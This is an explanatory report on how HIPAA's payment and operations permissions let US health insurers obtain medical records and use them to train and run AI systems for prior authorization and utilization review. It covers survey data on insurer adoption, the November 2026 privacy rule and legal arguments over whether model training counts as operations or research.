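# Health data access rules and insurers' AI decision systems

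## Insurers, medical records and the decisions AI now helps to make

Health insurers in the United States decide whether much of the care they cover is medically necessary before they pay for it. Federal privacy law lets them obtain and use medical records for payment and certain business functions without the patient's consent. Insurers now also use records to build and operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort requests for care, approve some of them and prepare others for a human reviewer. Lawmakers wrote the rules on health data and the rules on coverage decisions separately, but AI connects the two, because an insurer can collect a record to pay one patient's bill and later use it to help decide whether to cover another patient's treatment.

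### Who pays for care

The term "health insurance" covers several different arrangements. State insurance departments supervise commercial insurers, which sell policies to individuals and employers, collect premiums and bear the cost of claims. Many employers instead pay their workers' medical bills from their own money and hire an administrator to process claims and review requests. In these self-funded plans, the administrator is often a company that also sells insurance, so workers may carry a card with a familiar insurer's name and never learn that their employer pays the bills.

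Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers a monthly sum per member to provide the benefits. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund jointly for people on low incomes, also relies heavily on private companies that receive a fixed payment per member, an arrangement called Medicaid managed care. A company on a fixed payment gains when it spends less on care, so it has a reason to refuse useful treatment as well as useless treatment.

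A patient's protections also depend on the type of plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance law. Most workers with coverage through a job are in such plans, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF. State limits on insurers' use of AI therefore leave out much of the state's working population. Medicare Advantage follows federal rules, and Medicaid plans follow federal rules plus the terms each state writes into its contracts.

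### One request, from order to appeal

Suppose a woman has had back pain for two months and her doctor orders an MRI scan of her lower spine. The clinic's staff check whether her plan requires prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval before the scan. If it does, they send the insurer her member number, codes for the diagnosis and the scan, and usually some notes from her visits. Staff or software at the insurer confirm that she is a member and that the plan covers such scans, then compare the request with written criteria. For a scan like hers, these commonly require several weeks of treatment without improvement, or signs of nerve damage that would make waiting unsafe.

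A clear match brings approval, sometimes within seconds. An unclear case typically goes to a nurse, who can approve it or pass it to a physician working for the insurer. That physician may approve the scan, ask for more records or deny the request, and the woman's own doctor can often argue the case by telephone. After a denial, she or her doctor can file an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. If the insurer upholds the denial and she has private coverage, she can ask for an external review by an independent organisation. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal systems.

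Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, an insurer's checks on whether care is medically necessary. Insurers also review care in progress (concurrent review), for instance to decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing facility, and care that has already taken place (retrospective review). In claims adjudication, the insurer decides whether to pay a bill and how much. Much of this involves no medical judgement, such as checking whether the clinic billed twice or the patient's coverage had lapsed.

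Prior authorization applies to fewer than 7% of commercial medical claims, according to a count by AHIP, the insurers' trade association, reported in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). But the claims counted include routine visits and blood tests, so that small share can still include much of the expensive care. For Medicare Advantage in 2023, Carroll (2025), in slides for state insurance legislators, cites KFF figures showing that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. This does not show that four in five denials were wrong, because people probably appeal their strongest cases and an appeal often supplies a document that the first request lacked. Insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten at least in part, and it is unknown how the unappealed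 denials would have fared.

In *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) suggest that prior authorization may be "a necessary evil". It adds to physicians' burnout and delays care that patients need, but it also lets payers avoid redundant, expensive or ineffective care. AI appeals to both physicians and payers because most requests are eventually approved, and software that quickly approved the obvious ones would save everyone work.

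### What billing codes leave out

An insurer gets claims data by processing bills. The data include codes for diagnoses and services, dates, prices, and whether the insurer paid. They cover every clinic, hospital and pharmacy that billed the insurer for a member, in a uniform format that a computer can read easily.

Claims also contain little clinical detail. In the back pain case, they would show a diagnosis code, three office visits and six sessions of physical therapy. They would not show whether the therapy helped or that the doctor found weakness in the left leg, the two facts that decide the request under the usual criteria. A claim for a blood test shows that a laboratory ran the test but not the result. Each code also carries a price, and KFF points out that clinics' own AI tools can help them choose codes that pay more.

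The clinical record contains what the codes omit: the doctor's notes, test results, images, medication lists and care plans. But each clinic has only its own part, and much of the content is free text that until recently a person had to read. In a survey by state regulators, insurers described tools that scan medical records to see whether a patient meets clinical criteria, and others that pull the relevant passages out of scanned documents for a nurse or doctor. These tools make the notes far more valuable to an insurer than they were when reading them took a nurse's time. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the notes often lack information on a patient's support at home, and a model that works from the notes alone will miss it.

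### HIPAA, and the difference between training and running a model

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy of these records. Its privacy rules apply to health plans, providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. The law calls these organisations covered entities, and the identifiable health information they hold is protected health information. A contractor that handles this information for a covered entity, such as a software company that reviews scan requests for an insurer, is a business associate. It must sign a contract that limits what it does with the records, and parts of HIPAA also apply to it directly.

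HIPAA applies to a technology vendor working for a patient's insurer, but not to an app to which the patient sends her own record. KFF's statement that HIPAA does not apply to technology companies is therefore too broad. The same company can also have two roles under HIPAA. It is a covered entity when it sells insurance, and a business associate with narrower rights over the records when it administers an employer's self-funded plan. This difference matters when the company wants to combine records from both lines of business.

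It would usually want to do so for training. Training a model means fitting it to many past records with known outcomes, such as 500,000 old scan requests and the reviewers' decisions on them. Running the model means applying it to one new request. Running it on the request from the woman with back pain uses her record to decide her own case, which is close to what a patient would expect. Training uses her record, perhaps years later, to influence decisions about other people, and she gains nothing from it directly.

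### The regulators' survey

The best public evidence on how far health insurers have adopted AI comes from a survey by state insurance commissioners, working through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). On 31 October 2024, sixteen states used their examination powers to send health insurers a questionnaire, with answers due by 22 January 2025. It went to companies that did business in one of those states and had more than $250 million in annual premiums nationwide, and to others with a significant share of a market there. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84%) already used AI somewhere in their operations, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

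Three other widely cited figures from the survey are 37% for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication and 56% for utilization management. Each combines insurers that had an AI system in production with insurers that expected to have one within a year. Mello and colleagues give them as the shares of insurers that reported using AI for each purpose, which overstates the companies' answers.

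| Function | In production | Expected within a year | Both together | In production, among insurers with any use or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 16 (17%) | 34 (37%) | 29% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 10 (11%) | 41 (44%) | 62% |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 10 (11%) | 52 (56%) | 70% |

The last column comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum by the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner who led the work. The column's percentages are higher because they leave out companies with no AI in the function and no plans for any.

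Even the count of 18 is doubtful, because in another part of the questionnaire 29 sellers of individual policies said they had AI in production to review prior authorization requests for approval. Some companies may have forgotten their vendors' tools when they answered the general question, in which case the true share at the start of 2025 was closer to a third than a fifth. The 56% is a broad figure, because NAIC counted many activities as utilization management. Among 54 sellers of individual policies that used or considered AI for this purpose, 42 named work to prevent hospital readmissions and 39 named wellness activities, but only 24 named review before care and 14 named review during it.

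Insurers were much more willing to let AI approve requests than deny them. Of the 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 used, planned or were exploring AI to review requests for approval. Nine were doing so for denials, and four of those had a system in production. This is only partly reassuring, because a tool that approves the easy requests also determines which ones a human examines with suspicion, and a tool that summarises the file influences what that human notices. State regulators took the same view when they refused a life insurers' association's request to exempt algorithms that make no decisions of their own from a new examination tool. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), they reasoned that such systems still influence decisions.

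Of the 84 companies that answered questions about testing, 63 said they tested their models' results for bias, 59 said they audited their models, and 69 said they documented accuracy. The answers give little information about how well the companies did this. Some insurers described their methods at length, while one wrote only that it used an "industry standard approach".

Disclosure was weaker, with only 11 of 48 companies telling doctors how and when they or their vendors used AI. For data not covered by federal credit-reporting law, 36% said they told consumers what they collected and how they used it. Yet 92% reported having AI principles modelled on the NAIC's, which include a commitment to transparency.

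The survey has limits that affect almost any use of it. It covered fully insured major medical policies and student plans but left out self-funded plans, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, which cover a large part of the insured population. It counted companies, so an insurer that ran ten requests through a model had the same weight as one that ran ten million. Its definition of AI included generalized linear models, a statistical method that actuaries have used for decades. The states promised not to use the answers to judge compliance, which may have made companies more candid but meant that nobody checked what they wrote.

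The other difficulty is that the answers are nearly two years old, and Humphreys said at the time that AI in insurance was "moving pretty quickly", as InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reported. The regulators have since focused on examining individual companies. Twelve states have been piloting a set of questions about insurers' AI systems since March 2026, and minutes from NAIC (2026) record a plan to adopt the final version at the autumn meeting. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was widening the pilot. An examination can check a company's description of itself, which a questionnaire cannot, but it will not necessarily produce new industry-wide figures.

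### Five parts of control

Control over a system like this has five parts, which different organizations may hold. A vendor may design the model, an insurer may decide how strictly to apply it, and a state legislature may forbid some uses of it.

- Who holds the data. The clinic has the note about the woman's weak left leg, and the insurer has the bills from everywhere she went. An insurer that obtains the notes as well can train a model that the clinic has no means to build.
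- Who sets the model's objective, that is, what it learns to predict. A model can estimate whether a reviewer would have approved the scan, or whether the scan would change the woman's treatment. KFF recalls a study of algorithms that used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who have less access to care and so cost less.
- Who sets the cut-off. One insurer told the regulators about a vendor's tool that estimates, from past authorizations, the probability that a request is medically necessary, and approves it above a fixed threshold. If the insurer raises that threshold from 80% to 95%, a request that scores 90% now waits for a nurse, although the model is exactly the same.
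- Who decides where the system operates. Several insurers said that they let vendors automate approvals and never denials. The same scores could just as easily pick out which patients' hospital stays to review early, or which paid bills to reopen.
- Who can inspect or contest its results. The woman can appeal a denial, but she is in no position to dispute a score that nobody mentioned to her or her doctor. Regulators sometimes can: in Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated review system at any time.

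## What the payment and operations permissions allow

An insurer needs legal permission both to receive a clinical record from a clinic or hospital and to use it. Under HIPAA, a covered entity may not use or disclose protected health information unless the patient authorizes it in writing or an exception applies. The exceptions for treatment, payment and health care operations cover most everyday sharing of records. Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) defines these three terms in section 164.501 and sets out who may share records with whom in section 164.506.

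The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote these rules and enforces them. In 2003 guidance that is still on its website, HHS reasons that many people expect clinicians and insurers to use their information to treat them, to bill for the treatment and, "to some extent", to run the business. A clinic may ask for consent to these uses but does not have to. The form that patients sign at the reception desk usually just acknowledges that they received a privacy notice, and signing it does not change what the clinic may send to an insurer.

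### Treatment, payment and operations

Treatment covers what providers do when they give care, coordinate it with one another, consult and refer. The treatment permission has the loosest conditions of the three, but an insurer that reviews and pays for a scan is not treating anyone, so it has to rely on the payment and operations permissions.

Payment includes an insurer's work to collect premiums, decide whether it must cover a service, and pay for it. The definition explicitly includes medical necessity review and every form of utilization review. These activities must relate to the person who received the care. An insurer is therefore carrying out a payment activity when it runs a model on a patient's request to decide that request.

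Operations, unlike payment, need not relate to a particular patient. The definition is a closed list of six groups of activities, all of which must relate to the functions that make the organisation a covered entity. An insurer may use its existing records for any of the six, but a hospital may send it records for only some of them.

| Paragraph of the definition | Activities | May a hospital send records for the insurer's work of this kind? |
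|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality assessment, clinical guidelines, population-based work to improve health or reduce costs, case management, care coordination | Yes, if both have a relationship with the patient |
| 2 | Evaluating clinicians and health plans, training, accreditation, credentialing | Yes, on the same condition |
| 3 | Underwriting, premium rating, renewing or replacing insurance contracts, reinsurance | No |
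| 4 | Medical review, legal services, audits, fraud detection, compliance | Only to detect fraud and abuse or check compliance, on the same condition |
| 5 | Business planning, cost management, payment methods, coverage policies | No |
| 6 | General administration, customer service, grievances, sale of the business, making de-identified data | No |

### What a provider may send

Under 164.506(c)(1), a covered entity may use or disclose records for its own treatment, payment and operations. Paragraph (2) lets it disclose them for any provider's treatment of patients, and paragraph (3) for the payment activities of another covered entity or provider. Clinical records ordinarily reach insurers under paragraph (3), which lets a clinic send an insurer the notes it needs to decide whether to pay.

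Paragraph (4) covers the recipient's operations and is much stricter. Both organisations must have, or have had, a relationship with the patient, and the record must pertain to that relationship. The purpose must fall within one of the first two groups in the table, which HHS calls quality-related, or concern fraud and abuse detection or compliance. HHS gives the example of a provider that sends records to a health plan so the plan can calculate its scores on a standard set of quality measures.

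"Quality-related" is broader than it sounds, because the first group includes population-based work to reduce health care costs. An insurer could request hospital notes on all its members with heart failure to find those likely to return to hospital within a month, and fairly call that quality work. It could not request the same notes to price next year's contracts. But the insurer states the purpose, and the hospital has little means of checking it. The relationship condition is harder to get around, and it stops an insurer from collecting hospital records on people it has never covered, even if they would be a useful comparison group.

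Paragraph (5) lets organizations that work together closely enough to count as one arrangement share records for their joint operations. Examples are a hospital and the independent doctors who practise there, or an employer's health plan and the insurer that covers it.

HIPAA permits a hospital to share records with an insurer for payment and operations but does not require it to. It does require the hospital to give records to patients who ask for them and to HHS investigators. Hospitals face pressure to share records with insurers because of contracts and because insurers can refuse payment when the notes do not arrive.

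### What the insurer may do with a record it holds

Once an insurer has a record, paragraph (1) lets it use that record for its own operations, in all six groups. Section 164.506 does not limit the insurer to the purpose for which it received the record. For example, a hospital could not send an insurer 10,000 therapy notes for business planning, but the insurer may use the same notes for that purpose if they arrive one at a time in support of requests for payment.

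An insurer that holds notes from several thousand nursing facility stays may compare the facilities' costs and drop the expensive ones from its network, since that is cost management. It may also study how quickly patients recover and shorten the stay it approves by default, because the fifth group expressly includes "development or improvement of methods of payment or coverage policies". Under that phrase, the insurer can use one patient's recovery record in decisions about other patients, and insurers have good reason to argue that the phrase also covers training a model. The insurer may also use the notes to price an employer's contract, although the Affordable Care Act separately bars it from setting premiums by health status for individuals and small employers.

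Other uses fall outside the list. The insurer needs each patient's authorization to sell the notes or use them to market another company's walking frames. A study whose main aim is to add to general knowledge counts as research, which requires either authorization or another route, such as a waiver from a review board. The insurer may not give identifiable notes to a sister company that sells life insurance, because life insurance is not a covered function. It also may not give them to a rival insurer for the rival's business planning. Most of these restrictions no longer apply if the insurer first de-identifies the notes to HIPAA's standard, which is itself a listed operation.

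The list names coverage policies outright, which supports this reading. A patient's lawyer could object that HHS wrote of people expecting their information to serve the business "to some extent", and that few people who send notes to get a nursing stay approved expect the insurer to mine them for a new coverage policy. That is a fair criticism of the rule, but it does little to change how the rule should be read, because HHS offered patients' expectations as its reason for the permission, not as a condition of it.

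Several other duties constrain the insurer. Its uses of health data must match its published notice of privacy practices, but the insurer writes the notice. A contract with a hospital may limit reuse, if the hospital had the bargaining power to insist on a limit. Congress also left stricter state privacy laws in force, as HHS (2002) noted when it amended the rules.

Enforcement is weak mainly because patients cannot see how their records are used and shared. They have a right to a list of certain disclosures, but it leaves out those made for treatment, payment and operations, as well as an organisation's internal uses. A patient who suspects misuse can complain to HHS but cannot sue under HIPAA.

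### The minimum necessary duty

Under 164.502(b), a covered entity must make reasonable efforts to limit what it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The duty does not apply when a provider requests or receives records for treatment. A hospital may therefore send a patient's whole chart to a specialist, but it should send an insurer only what the insurer needs.

Under 164.514(d), a covered entity can follow a standing protocol for routine disclosures and requests, such as a list of the documents that support a request for a spinal scan. It must assess unusual ones individually. It must also work out which kinds of records its staff need for their jobs, and limit their access accordingly. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

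Section 164.514(d) also shifts much of this judgement to the insurer. When another covered entity requests records, the provider may treat the request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable in the circumstances. This has some logic because the insurer knows its own criteria and has its own duty not to ask for too much. The provider may still object and send less, but arguing over the scope of a request delays its payment, and its staff would have to read the chart to decide what to leave out. In practice, the insurer therefore largely decides what it receives.

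Insurers could use AI to challenge that view, arguing that the whole chart is now necessary because software can read it cheaply and may find useful signals anywhere in it. The better answer is that necessity depends on the purpose, which is to apply written criteria. If the criteria for a scan require six weeks of treatment and signs of nerve damage, the insurer needs those facts but not the patient's gynaecological history, even if including it would make the model slightly more accurate. The rule's wording, "reasonably necessary", could support either argument.

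### Records with stronger protection

Psychotherapy notes have the strongest protection. With narrow exceptions, anyone other than the therapist who wrote them needs the patient's authorization to use them, even for payment, and an insurer may not require that authorization as a condition of payment. But the term covers only a therapist's notes on what was said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, medication, session times, test results, treatment plans and summaries of progress are ordinary clinical records. An insurer can therefore learn that a patient has severe depression, takes two drugs for it and has missed four sessions.

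Health insurers may not use genetic information for underwriting, which includes deciding who is eligible for a policy and what they pay. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results. HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) added this ban to the privacy rules but exempted insurers that sell long-term care policies. Underwriting does not include deciding whether care is medically appropriate for a patient who has asked the plan to cover it. An insurer may therefore ask for a woman's genetic test result before it agrees to pay for preventive breast surgery, and a model that reviews such requests may use the result.

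The same 2013 rule gave patients the right to one restriction that a provider must accept. If a patient pays in full for a visit or service and asks the provider not to tell the insurer, the provider may not disclose it for payment or operations, unless another law requires the disclosure. The patient has to know about the right, have the money and ask in time. The request binds only the provider who receives it, so a patient who wants to keep a prescription private must pay and ask again at the pharmacy. If the insurer later covers follow-up care, the provider may disclose the earlier visit if the insurer needs that information to judge whether the follow-up is necessary.

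Patients may ask for any other restriction on how an organisation uses their records for treatment, payment or operations. The organisation may refuse, but it must keep to any restriction it agrees to. An insurer with millions of members has no obvious reason to agree to keep one member's notes out of its analyses.

### One rehabilitation record

Suppose an 81-year-old man with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks his hip. A surgeon repairs it, and the hospital discharges him to a nursing facility for physical therapy. His record then moves as follows.

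| What happens | Provision | Minimum necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends his chart to the nursing facility | 164.506(c)(2), treatment | Does not apply |
| The facility asks the plan to approve 20 days and sends the therapist's assessment | 164.506(c)(3), the plan's payment activities | Applies; the facility may rely on the plan's request |
| A contractor reviews his weekly progress notes for the plan, which ends coverage on day 17 | 164.506(c)(1), the plan's own payment activities; 164.502(e), the contractor as business associate | Applies |
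| The plan asks the facility for his discharge record to measure quality | 164.506(c)(4), quality-related operations | Applies |
| Analysts at the plan compare his stay with 3,000 others, and the plan cuts its usual first approval from 20 days to 14 | 164.506(c)(1), the fifth group of operations | Applies to the analysts' access |
| The plan removes identifiers from all 3,000 records | 164.506(c)(1), the sixth group of operations | Applies until the data are de-identified, when HIPAA stops applying |

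None of these steps requires the man's authorization. The first three are about him, and he would probably expect them even if he disliked the result. The fifth is different because it uses his progress notes to help set a default for other people. No record moves between organisations at that step, so no hospital or nursing facility is in a position to object. Whether the shorter approval is lawful depends on Medicare's coverage rules, not HIPAA, and his plan must follow those rules regardless of its data.

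He has few ways to change this. If he asks the plan to leave his notes out of its analyses, the plan may refuse. He could pay for the whole stay himself and ask the facility to tell the plan nothing, but few people can afford weeks of nursing care. If he also sees a psychologist at the facility, the plan cannot get the psychologist's separate notes on their conversations, but it does get a line in his chart saying that low mood has reduced his effort in therapy. Moving to another insurer the following year does not help either, because HIPAA does not require the old plan to delete his record or stop using it.

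### The final rule of November 2026

The permissions have changed little since 2003, but HHS has now amended them. In 2018 it asked for comments on how the privacy rules might obstruct coordinated care, and many of its later proposals came from the replies, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. HHS published those proposals on 21 January 2021 and announced a final rule on 16 November 2026. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the rule's publication date as 19 November 2026 and its effective date as 19 January 2027.

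Covered entities must comply by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*), but they will have longer to amend some of their contracts with business associates (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The deadline matters for new duties, such as answering patients faster, but an insurer or hospital should be able to use a new permission as soon as the rule takes effect.

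HHS told GAO that the old standards may hinder the move to value-based care, in which insurers pay providers for keeping people well rather than for each service. The 2021 proposal included three changes that directly affect insurers, all about care coordination and case management. This work includes, for example, a nurse arranging a patient's follow-up visits or helping her find transport to dialysis.

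The existing definition of health care operations already lists case management and care coordination, but directly after "population-based activities". This left it unclear whether they covered an insurer's work with a single patient, which cannot count as treatment because insurers do not treat patients. The 2021 proposal would have made clear that they did. According to Gayed, HHS has kept this change in the final rule, which clarifies that care coordination and case management are operations.

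This strengthens an insurer's claim to clinical records. Care coordination belongs to the first group of operations, for which 164.506(c)(4) lets a hospital send records to an insurer. If coordinating one patient's care is enough, the insurer's nurse can ask for the chart of the man with the broken hip on the day he enters hospital, before anyone has submitted a bill or a request for approval. The insurer may then use that chart for its other operations, as it may use any record it holds.

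HHS adopted a new paragraph, 164.506(c)(6), that lets covered entities disclose records without authorization to social services agencies, community organisations, home care providers and similar bodies to coordinate an individual's care. In Gayed's example, an insurer's care manager speaks to a housing agency about a diabetic patient who misses appointments because of a housing problem. Gayed, who writes for investors, calls the new paragraph the rule's "sleeper provision" and presents an insurer's shares as the way to profit from it.

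The benefit to the patient could be real. But many community organisations are not covered entities, and HIPAA stops protecting a record once it reaches a recipient the law does not cover. The new paragraph mostly governs what an insurer discloses and has less effect on what it can learn. Still, a conversation with a housing agency usually goes both ways, and whatever the agency tells the care manager can join the insurer's file. Mello and colleagues found that clinical notes lack this kind of information about who has help at home.

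The 2021 proposal would also have lifted the minimum necessary duty from requests by insurers, and disclosures to them, for coordinating an individual's care. Neither Gayed's list of the final rule's main changes nor Pennic's includes this exemption, so it is unclear whether HHS adopted, narrowed or dropped it. The amended text of 164.502(b)(2), which lists the exceptions to the duty, would settle the question. The exemption matters more for insurers than the other two changes.

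With the exemption, an insurer's care manager could request a patient's entire chart without justifying the need for all of it, and the hospital would have no duty to trim it. The insurer could then use the contents for its other operations, subject only to the limits on its own staff's access. Without the exemption, the care manager must still ask only for what the task requires and specifically justify any request for a whole record. Either way, requests made to decide coverage would be limited to what the task requires, because utilization review is not care coordination.

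That boundary is harder to apply in practice than to write into a regulation. A nurse who calls a nursing facility to plan a patient's return home is coordinating care, but she also learns how much longer the patient is likely to need a bed that the insurer is paying for. If insurers can get more of the record by labelling a request "care coordination" instead of "concurrent review", they will have a reason to do so.

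For providers, a disclosure's label already affects whether the minimum necessary duty applies. In 2025, HHS confirmed that providers may disclose records to value-based care arrangements for treatment, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *New and Updated HIPAA Privacy Rule FAQs*. The duty does not apply to those disclosures, but it does apply to disclosures to the insurer that pays for the arrangement.

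Other changes strengthen patients' access to their own records. A hospital or insurer will have 15 calendar days to answer a request, down from 30. It may extend the deadline once by up to 30 days, twice the extension that HHS proposed in 2021. Access through a patient portal or a personal health app will be free. According to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), the rule distinguishes apps that mainly serve the individual from products that act for a health care organisation. An app that an insurer runs for its members is one of these products, and the insurer may use the records in it under the ordinary permissions.

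The shorter deadline applies to insurers' own files, which can help a patient challenge a decision. The right of access covers claims and case management records and any other record that an insurer uses, even in part, to make decisions about the individual. This arguably includes a score that a model gave to a patient's request, if the insurer kept the score in the patient's file. The right does not cover the cut-off that the insurer applied to the score, or the other patients' records used to train the model.

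## When training a model counts as an insurer's operations

HIPAA does not mention model training, so an insurer that wants to train a model on its members' old records must classify the work under one of the law's existing categories. Research normally requires the members' authorization, while payment and operations do not. HIPAA gives vendors no general permission to use records for their own commercial purposes.

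HHS has not said which category applies. Most of the published analysis comes from law firms that advise hospitals, insurers and technology companies. It is informed opinion, but the firms' clients generally stand to gain from using the data.

### Payment, operations or research

Running a model on a patient's request is payment, but training one fits that category poorly, because payment activities must relate to the person who received the care. The definition in eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* also lists "related health care data processing", but the phrase comes at the end of an item on billing, claims management and collections, so it gives an insurer only weak support for treating the building of a new system as payment. Training and payment overlap only if a model learns from each request while deciding it.

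Operations is a better fit. An insurer could cite cost management and coverage policies in the fifth group, medical review in the fourth, and protocol development in the first. An insurer could have a nurse read 500 old scan requests and write a better checklist from them without asking the patients' permission. Its lawyers would describe training on 500,000 requests as the same exercise on a larger scale. The words on cost management and medical review are broad enough to cover most such projects, though a critic could reply that a model which predicts reviewers' decisions applies a coverage policy and does not improve one.

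The argument that training is research is stronger. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Training is systematic because developers set a goal, fit the model and test it on records they held back. In a 2023 article, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the resulting knowledge can be generalizable if the developer intends to apply the model beyond the population studied. The firm notes that HHS's Office for Human Research Protections does not treat publication as the deciding factor in whether work is research, and that HHS counts a drug company's commercial trials as research.

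Every predictive model generalizes in the statistical sense, since developers train it on past cases to use it on new ones. If that were enough to make the work research, an insurer's forecast of next year's hip fractures would be research too, and few models would count as operations. HHS distinguishes the two by the activity's primary purpose, according to Adam Greene, a former HHS regulator, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *More Data Please!* (2020). Greene thinks a provider that hires a company to build AI mainly for its own patients is arguably conducting operations, while a project aimed mainly at generalizable knowledge is research. Building a tool to sell without publishing anything "remains a gray area", though Greene thinks there is a case for calling it research.

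Insurers have a reason to prefer the fifth group of the definition over the first, because the first excludes studies whose primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge and the fifth does not. An insurer that classifies its training project as cost management, under the fifth group, would still have to explain why the project does not meet the separate definition of research.

An insurer might still be able to train the model if the work counted as research. Collecting signatures from 500,000 people is impractical, but HIPAA allows two alternatives. An institutional review board or a privacy board can waive authorization if the project poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, and a privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the insurer or the study's sponsor. Alternatively, the insurer can remove most direct identifiers, keep details such as dates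 and towns, and share the resulting "limited data set" under an agreement that restricts its use. For patients, the main difference is that board review gives at least one outsider a chance to object.

A bolder argument is that training needs no permission because it is not a "use" of records. In 2000, HHS wrote that it interpreted "use" to cover uses of what computer processing produces, "not the internal computer processing that generates the product". Greene writes that, on this basis, one could reasonably argue that nobody has used the records if software learns from them and no person reads them. But Greene advises caution, because HHS later treated a ransomware attacker's encryption of records as a disclosure, even though no person needs to see the records in such an attack.

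HHS also weakened the argument in a 2008 answer on networks that exchange records, *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*. It stated that de-identifying records is itself a use, and software can do this without anyone reading the output. A trained model is also arguably a "product" of the processing, so an insurer that relied on the 2000 comment would still have to justify what it did with the model.

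### Which facts move the answer

Training a model with the same code and records can count as an insurer's operations or not, depending on what the parties plan to do with the result. Greene suggests that lawyers look at how money flows between the parties and who owns the intellectual property, since both affect how a regulator would see the training's purpose.

| Fact | Favours the insurer's operations | Favours research or a vendor's own business |
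|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | The insurer, for its own members | Other insurers, or anyone who buys it |
| Whether anyone sells it | Nobody does | The insurer or the vendor licenses it |
| Whether it serves other clients | Only clients that supplied records, for their own operations | Clients that supplied nothing |
| Who pays whom | The insurer pays for the work | The developer pays, or cuts its price, to get the records |
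| Who owns it | The insurer | The vendor |

No single fact decides whether training a model counts as an insurer's operations. For example, a vendor could own a model that only one insurer uses, and training it might still serve that insurer's operations.

According to the HHS commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, commenters on the original privacy rules worried about analyses that begin as operations and later become research. HHS answered, according to Greene, that the organisation should document the change. That works for a study still in progress, but an insurer might train a model for its own reviewers and decide two years later to license it to competitors. It may need no further access to the records, in which case there would be no new use of them for the research rules to govern. The insurer's original intention then matters a great deal, and the best evidence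 of it is in the insurer's own files.

### The insurer's own team

An insurer whose own data scientists train the model relies on section 164.506(c)(1), which permits it to use records for its own operations. This is the safest of the common arrangements, because one organisation holds the records, trains the model and uses the results.

The case for counting training as an insurer's operations is weakest when the company is not acting as an insurer. Suppose 300,000 of the 500,000 scan requests came from employers' self-funded plans, whose records the company holds only as a business associate. A model that helps the company's insurance business does not serve those plans' operations. Contracts can let a business associate pool records from several covered entities, but the definition of that permission applies to records it received as a business associate of each. The company holds its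 own members' records as an insurer, so on a literal reading it cannot use this permission to combine them with the employers' records. It could de-identify the employers' records first, if the contracts allow it, or train a separate model for the plans that supplied them.

Insurers must also meet the minimum necessary duty when they train models. Greene sees "natural friction" between that duty and developers' demand for data, and advises organisations to replace names with codes and record why they need each field. Stricter laws protect some records, such as those of federally assisted addiction treatment programmes and, in many states, HIV and mental health records. An insurer may have to leave these out, which is difficult because a mention of methadone can appear anywhere in a therapist's notes.

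### A vendor working for one insurer

A vendor that trains a model for one insurer gets its permission to use health data from that insurer, through a business associate contract, so the training is allowed only if it counts as part of the insurer's own operations.

Training is harder to count as the insurer's operations when the vendor uses the records to improve its own product. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) observed that most of these contracts let the vendor use records for its own "proper management and administration", that the privacy rules do not define the phrase, and that HHS had offered little guidance on it. A vendor might argue that improving its product is part of managing its business, but that reading would allow almost any commercial use and leave very little of the limits on business associates. Greene thinks activities for a business associate's own benefit are not health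 care operations.

A vendor that keeps a separate copy of the model for each insurer can plausibly say that it uses each insurer's records only for that insurer. But if it uses corrections from all its clients to update a single shared model, each client's patient data helps build a product for the others.

In May 2026, Morgan Lewis wrote that organisations cannot use protected health information to train a general-purpose model, even if their first use of the information is permitted as treatment, payment or operations. The firm considers training possible only in a closed, proprietary system, with the right permissions and a plan for destroying the data. HIPAA has no rule that names general-purpose models, so this is the firm's inference. It follows fairly naturally from the definition of operations, because a model that anyone can use serves far more than one insurer's functions.

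Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) also warns insurers and hospitals to check what rights they give up, since many vendors' contracts now let the vendor de-identify and pool data. An insurer that reopens a contract to comply with the final rule of November 2026 could settle the terms on model training at the same time.

### A vendor pooling several insurers' records

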